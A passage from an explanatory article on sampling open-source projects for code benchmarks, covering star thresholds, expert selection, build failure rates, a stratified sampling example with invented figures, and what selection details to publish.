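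Filtering, which included a minimum of 50 stars, reportedly cut the list only from about seven million repositories to 6.57 million. That minimum should have removed far more, since the same paper reports that 99.88% of C and C++ projects have fewer than 500 stars. Either the count comes from an earlier stage or the filter didn't work as described, and publishing the query would show which.

### Asking experts

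Java projects relevant to software companies are easier to recognise than to define. To collect them, Lewowski and Madeyski (2020), in *Creating evolving project data sets in software engineering*, started with GitHub accounts belonging to large foundations, such as Apache and Eclipse, and to the 30 companies contributing most to open source. They removed inactive and very new projects, then the lowest quarter by stars, forks, commits and amount of code. Their work grew out of a project at a software company.

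This left 792 projects, which they judged by hand. A relevant project needed documentation, a package or clear installation instructions, and a way to report faults or get help. It also couldn't be a collection of examples.

| Verdict | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 517 | 65% |
| Partly relevant | 118 | 15% |
| Samples, tests and other unstable code | 61 | 8% |
| Obsolete | 52 | 7% |
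| No proper documentation, installation or support | 44 | 6% |

More than a third of the projects from these companies and foundations did not meet the full standard, so a famous owner was not enough. Only 33 of the 61 sample projects had "sample", "example" or "demo" in their names, so a keyword filter would have missed nearly half of them.

The criteria describe a well-presented open-source product, which isn't quite the same as industrial software. A tidy hobby library could pass, while a payroll system that many companies depend on would fail if it had no manual. The starting list also leaves out companies known for a single product, such as the database maker Neo4j. Apache accounts for 42% of the projects.

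Having experts choose projects takes many hours, and the result depends on who the experts are. Their choices are easier to trust if two people judge each project separately and publish how often they agreed and which projects they rejected. Experts are most useful when no list of projects exists, as with the scientific tools in AInsteinBench. If there is a list, they can decide which projects are eligible and then leave the final choice to a random draw, so that their favourites have no advantage.

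### What if the projects don't build?

The usual objection to random samples is that they bring in projects nobody can use. It is well founded:

| Draw | Projects tried | Usable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF100, Java | 321 | 100 | 31% |
| Build-Bench, C and C++ | 385 | 148 | 38% |

Many of the projects rejected for SF100 had no files, some weren't really written in Java, and others needed old components that were no longer available. Build-Bench excluded projects that targeted another operating system, that contained nothing worth building, or that its human experts could not build. Sulír, Porubän and Chodarev (2024), in *Local Software Buildability across Java Versions (Registered Report)*, cite several studies in which 40% to 60% of attempts to build open-source Java projects failed.

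Missing tests are common too. In *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?*, 35.5% of the repositories had a folder named "tests" and 30% had one named "test", so at least 34.5% had neither, though some of these may keep their tests under another name. All the repositories studied had at least 100 stars, so a star threshold doesn't ensure that a project has tests.

Popular projects also take a lot of work to build. *CXXCrafter* (2025), which presents a tool that builds C and C++ programs automatically, reports that building 100 of the most popular ones by hand took about 153 hours, or an hour and a half each. The experts for Build-Bench, 12 graduate students, spent roughly 150 hours on 385 random projects. If that is their combined time, it comes to about 23 minutes per project tried and one hour per usable project. They may have given up sooner, but the random projects evidently did not take too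 much time.

The simplest remedy is to draw more projects than the benchmark needs. When Maj and colleagues wanted 19 projects for one experiment, they drew 30 and chose 19 at random from those the tool could process.

Extra draws restore the size of the sample but not its balance. Build-Bench's makers drew 385 projects because that number estimates a percentage to within five points, 19 times out of 20:

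1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2.

With 148 projects left, the margin of error grows to about eight percentage points. More importantly, the result now applies only to projects that a skilled person can build on Linux. That is a reasonable population for a test of automatic building, as long as the benchmark's makers state it. They should also compare the rejected projects with the rest on size, age and stars, so that readers can see what kind of software was excluded.

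### Choosing 20 C projects

Suppose a team wants to replace BinMetric's 20 projects while keeping its aim of testing how well models understand compiled code. The numbers in this example are invented.

**Population.** Analysts often find open-source C code inside other products, so the team chooses "C programs and libraries that Linux distributions ship in compiled form". It uses all the packages in one Debian release as its list. Unlike a GitHub search, this list includes projects developed elsewhere, such as SQLite, and volunteers have already worked out how to build each package. Somebody also had to want each package enough to maintain it, which excludes most homework projects without counting stars. The list doesn't include malware or manufacturers' private firmware, so the team can't claim that its results apply to them.

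A package qualifies for the list if at least 80% of its code is C, it has at least 2,000 lines, its licence allows reuse, and it isn't another version of a package already on the list. The team doesn't require recent commits, because old and finished libraries are common in compiled products. These criteria leave 4,000 packages.

**Strata.** A plain draw of 20 might include no cryptography at all, so the team divides the list into five groups, or strata, and draws four packages from each:

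| Stratum | Packages | Share of list | Drawn | A model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System tools | 1,200 | 30% | 4 | 40% |
| Applications and games | 1,200 | 30% | 4 | 30% |
| Networking and cryptography | 600 | 15% | 4 | 60% |
| Media and compression | 600 | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| Databases and data formats | 400 | 10% | 4 | 60% |

The team draws packages by putting each stratum in random order and checking them in turn until four have passed. Debian packages should pass more often than the 38% in Build-Bench, but even at that rate the team would need to try about 53 packages in all. At 23 minutes each, that would take about 20 hours, a third of the time Shang and colleagues spent annotating and checking BinMetric's questions.

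Each of the 20 packages must compile with the chosen settings and yield at least 50 functions long enough to make a question. The team takes 50 from each, for 1,000 in all, so that no large project dominates. It removes functions that appear in more than one package, since many C programs contain copies of the same libraries. Two programmers then read samples of the code without knowing where they came from and rate the structure and naming. The team includes these ratings in the published description but doesn't use them to choose packages. It also compares the 20 packages with the other 3,980 on size and age. If the sample looks odd, the team reports this but keeps the sample, because redrawing until the result looks right would no longer be random.

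**Score.** A plain average of the five scores is 48%. But the strata have different sizes, so the estimate for the whole list is

0.3 × 40% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 43.5%.

This is the score on an average package. A team more interested in widely used code could weight each package by its number of installations.

Twenty projects is still a small sample. If scores on packages within a stratum typically differ from the stratum's average by 15 points, the average score for the whole list has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Comparisons between models are more precise because all the models answer the same questions. Halving the margin would take about 80 projects, though the team could use fewer questions from each.

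### What stars are still good for

This selection doesn't use stars, but the team could still record them so that readers can see how well known the chosen projects are and look for signs that models do better on famous code. For a proper comparison, the team could first group the projects by star count, then draw the same number from each group.

Díaz and colleagues used stars in this way in their study of projects with AI agents. A simple random sample of 3,000 from the whole population would have included about 2,421 projects with no stars and only 95 with 10 to 100 stars. Instead, they drew the same number of projects from each of the three lower bands, as described earlier, which gave them enough projects in every band to compare.

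On GitHub, where no volunteers have sorted the projects, requiring a minimum of about ten stars is also a defensible way to remove exercises with little effort. The benchmark's makers should then state that minimum when they define the population, and ideally check a few dozen excluded projects to see what kinds of projects the minimum removed.

### What to publish

Other people can repeat a selection only if they know exactly how it was made. A list of project names isn't enough, because projects change and disappear. Lewowski and Madeyski found that about 1% of the projects in an earlier dataset had moved or disappeared within six months. Maj and colleagues saw one disappear while they were downloading it.

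| What to publish | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Date of the search, and the exact version of any dataset | Changes in stars, activity and the list itself |
| The query and membership test, as code that runs | Vague terms such as "high-star" or "actively maintained" |
| How the makers determined each project's language | Changes in GitHub's own labels, which have happened several times |
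| Random seed and method of drawing | A different sample from the same list |
| Identifier of the commit used from each project | Later changes to the code |
| Rejected projects, with reasons | Hidden bias in what was left out |
| A copy of the code, where licences allow | Deleted projects and rewritten histories |

A *random seed* is the starting value from which a computer generates its random choices, so the same seed and program give the same sample. Díaz and colleagues used a method that is especially easy to repeat. They joined each project's ID number to a fixed seed and ran the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. They then sorted the projects by that number and took the first 1,000 in each band. If a project is unusable, the next one on the list can replace it. Their seed contains a date, 17 August 2026. Announcing a seed before the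 draw would also show that nobody had tried several seeds and kept the most convenient sample.

When projects are selected in several stages, each stage needs to be recorded. *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* presents a language for describing such sequences, and points out that after several rounds of filtering, it can be unclear which list the final sample represents. Reporting how many projects remain after each step would make this clear, and would also have exposed the puzzle in Build-Bench.

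Lewowski and Madeyski recommend publishing the selection script so that others can update the set as software changes. Running the script a year later will produce different projects, which is useful for a new version of the benchmark, but checking an old score requires a frozen copy of the original code. EvoSuite's page *SF100 Benchmark* offers a download with the compiled code of all 100 SF100 projects and their dependencies.
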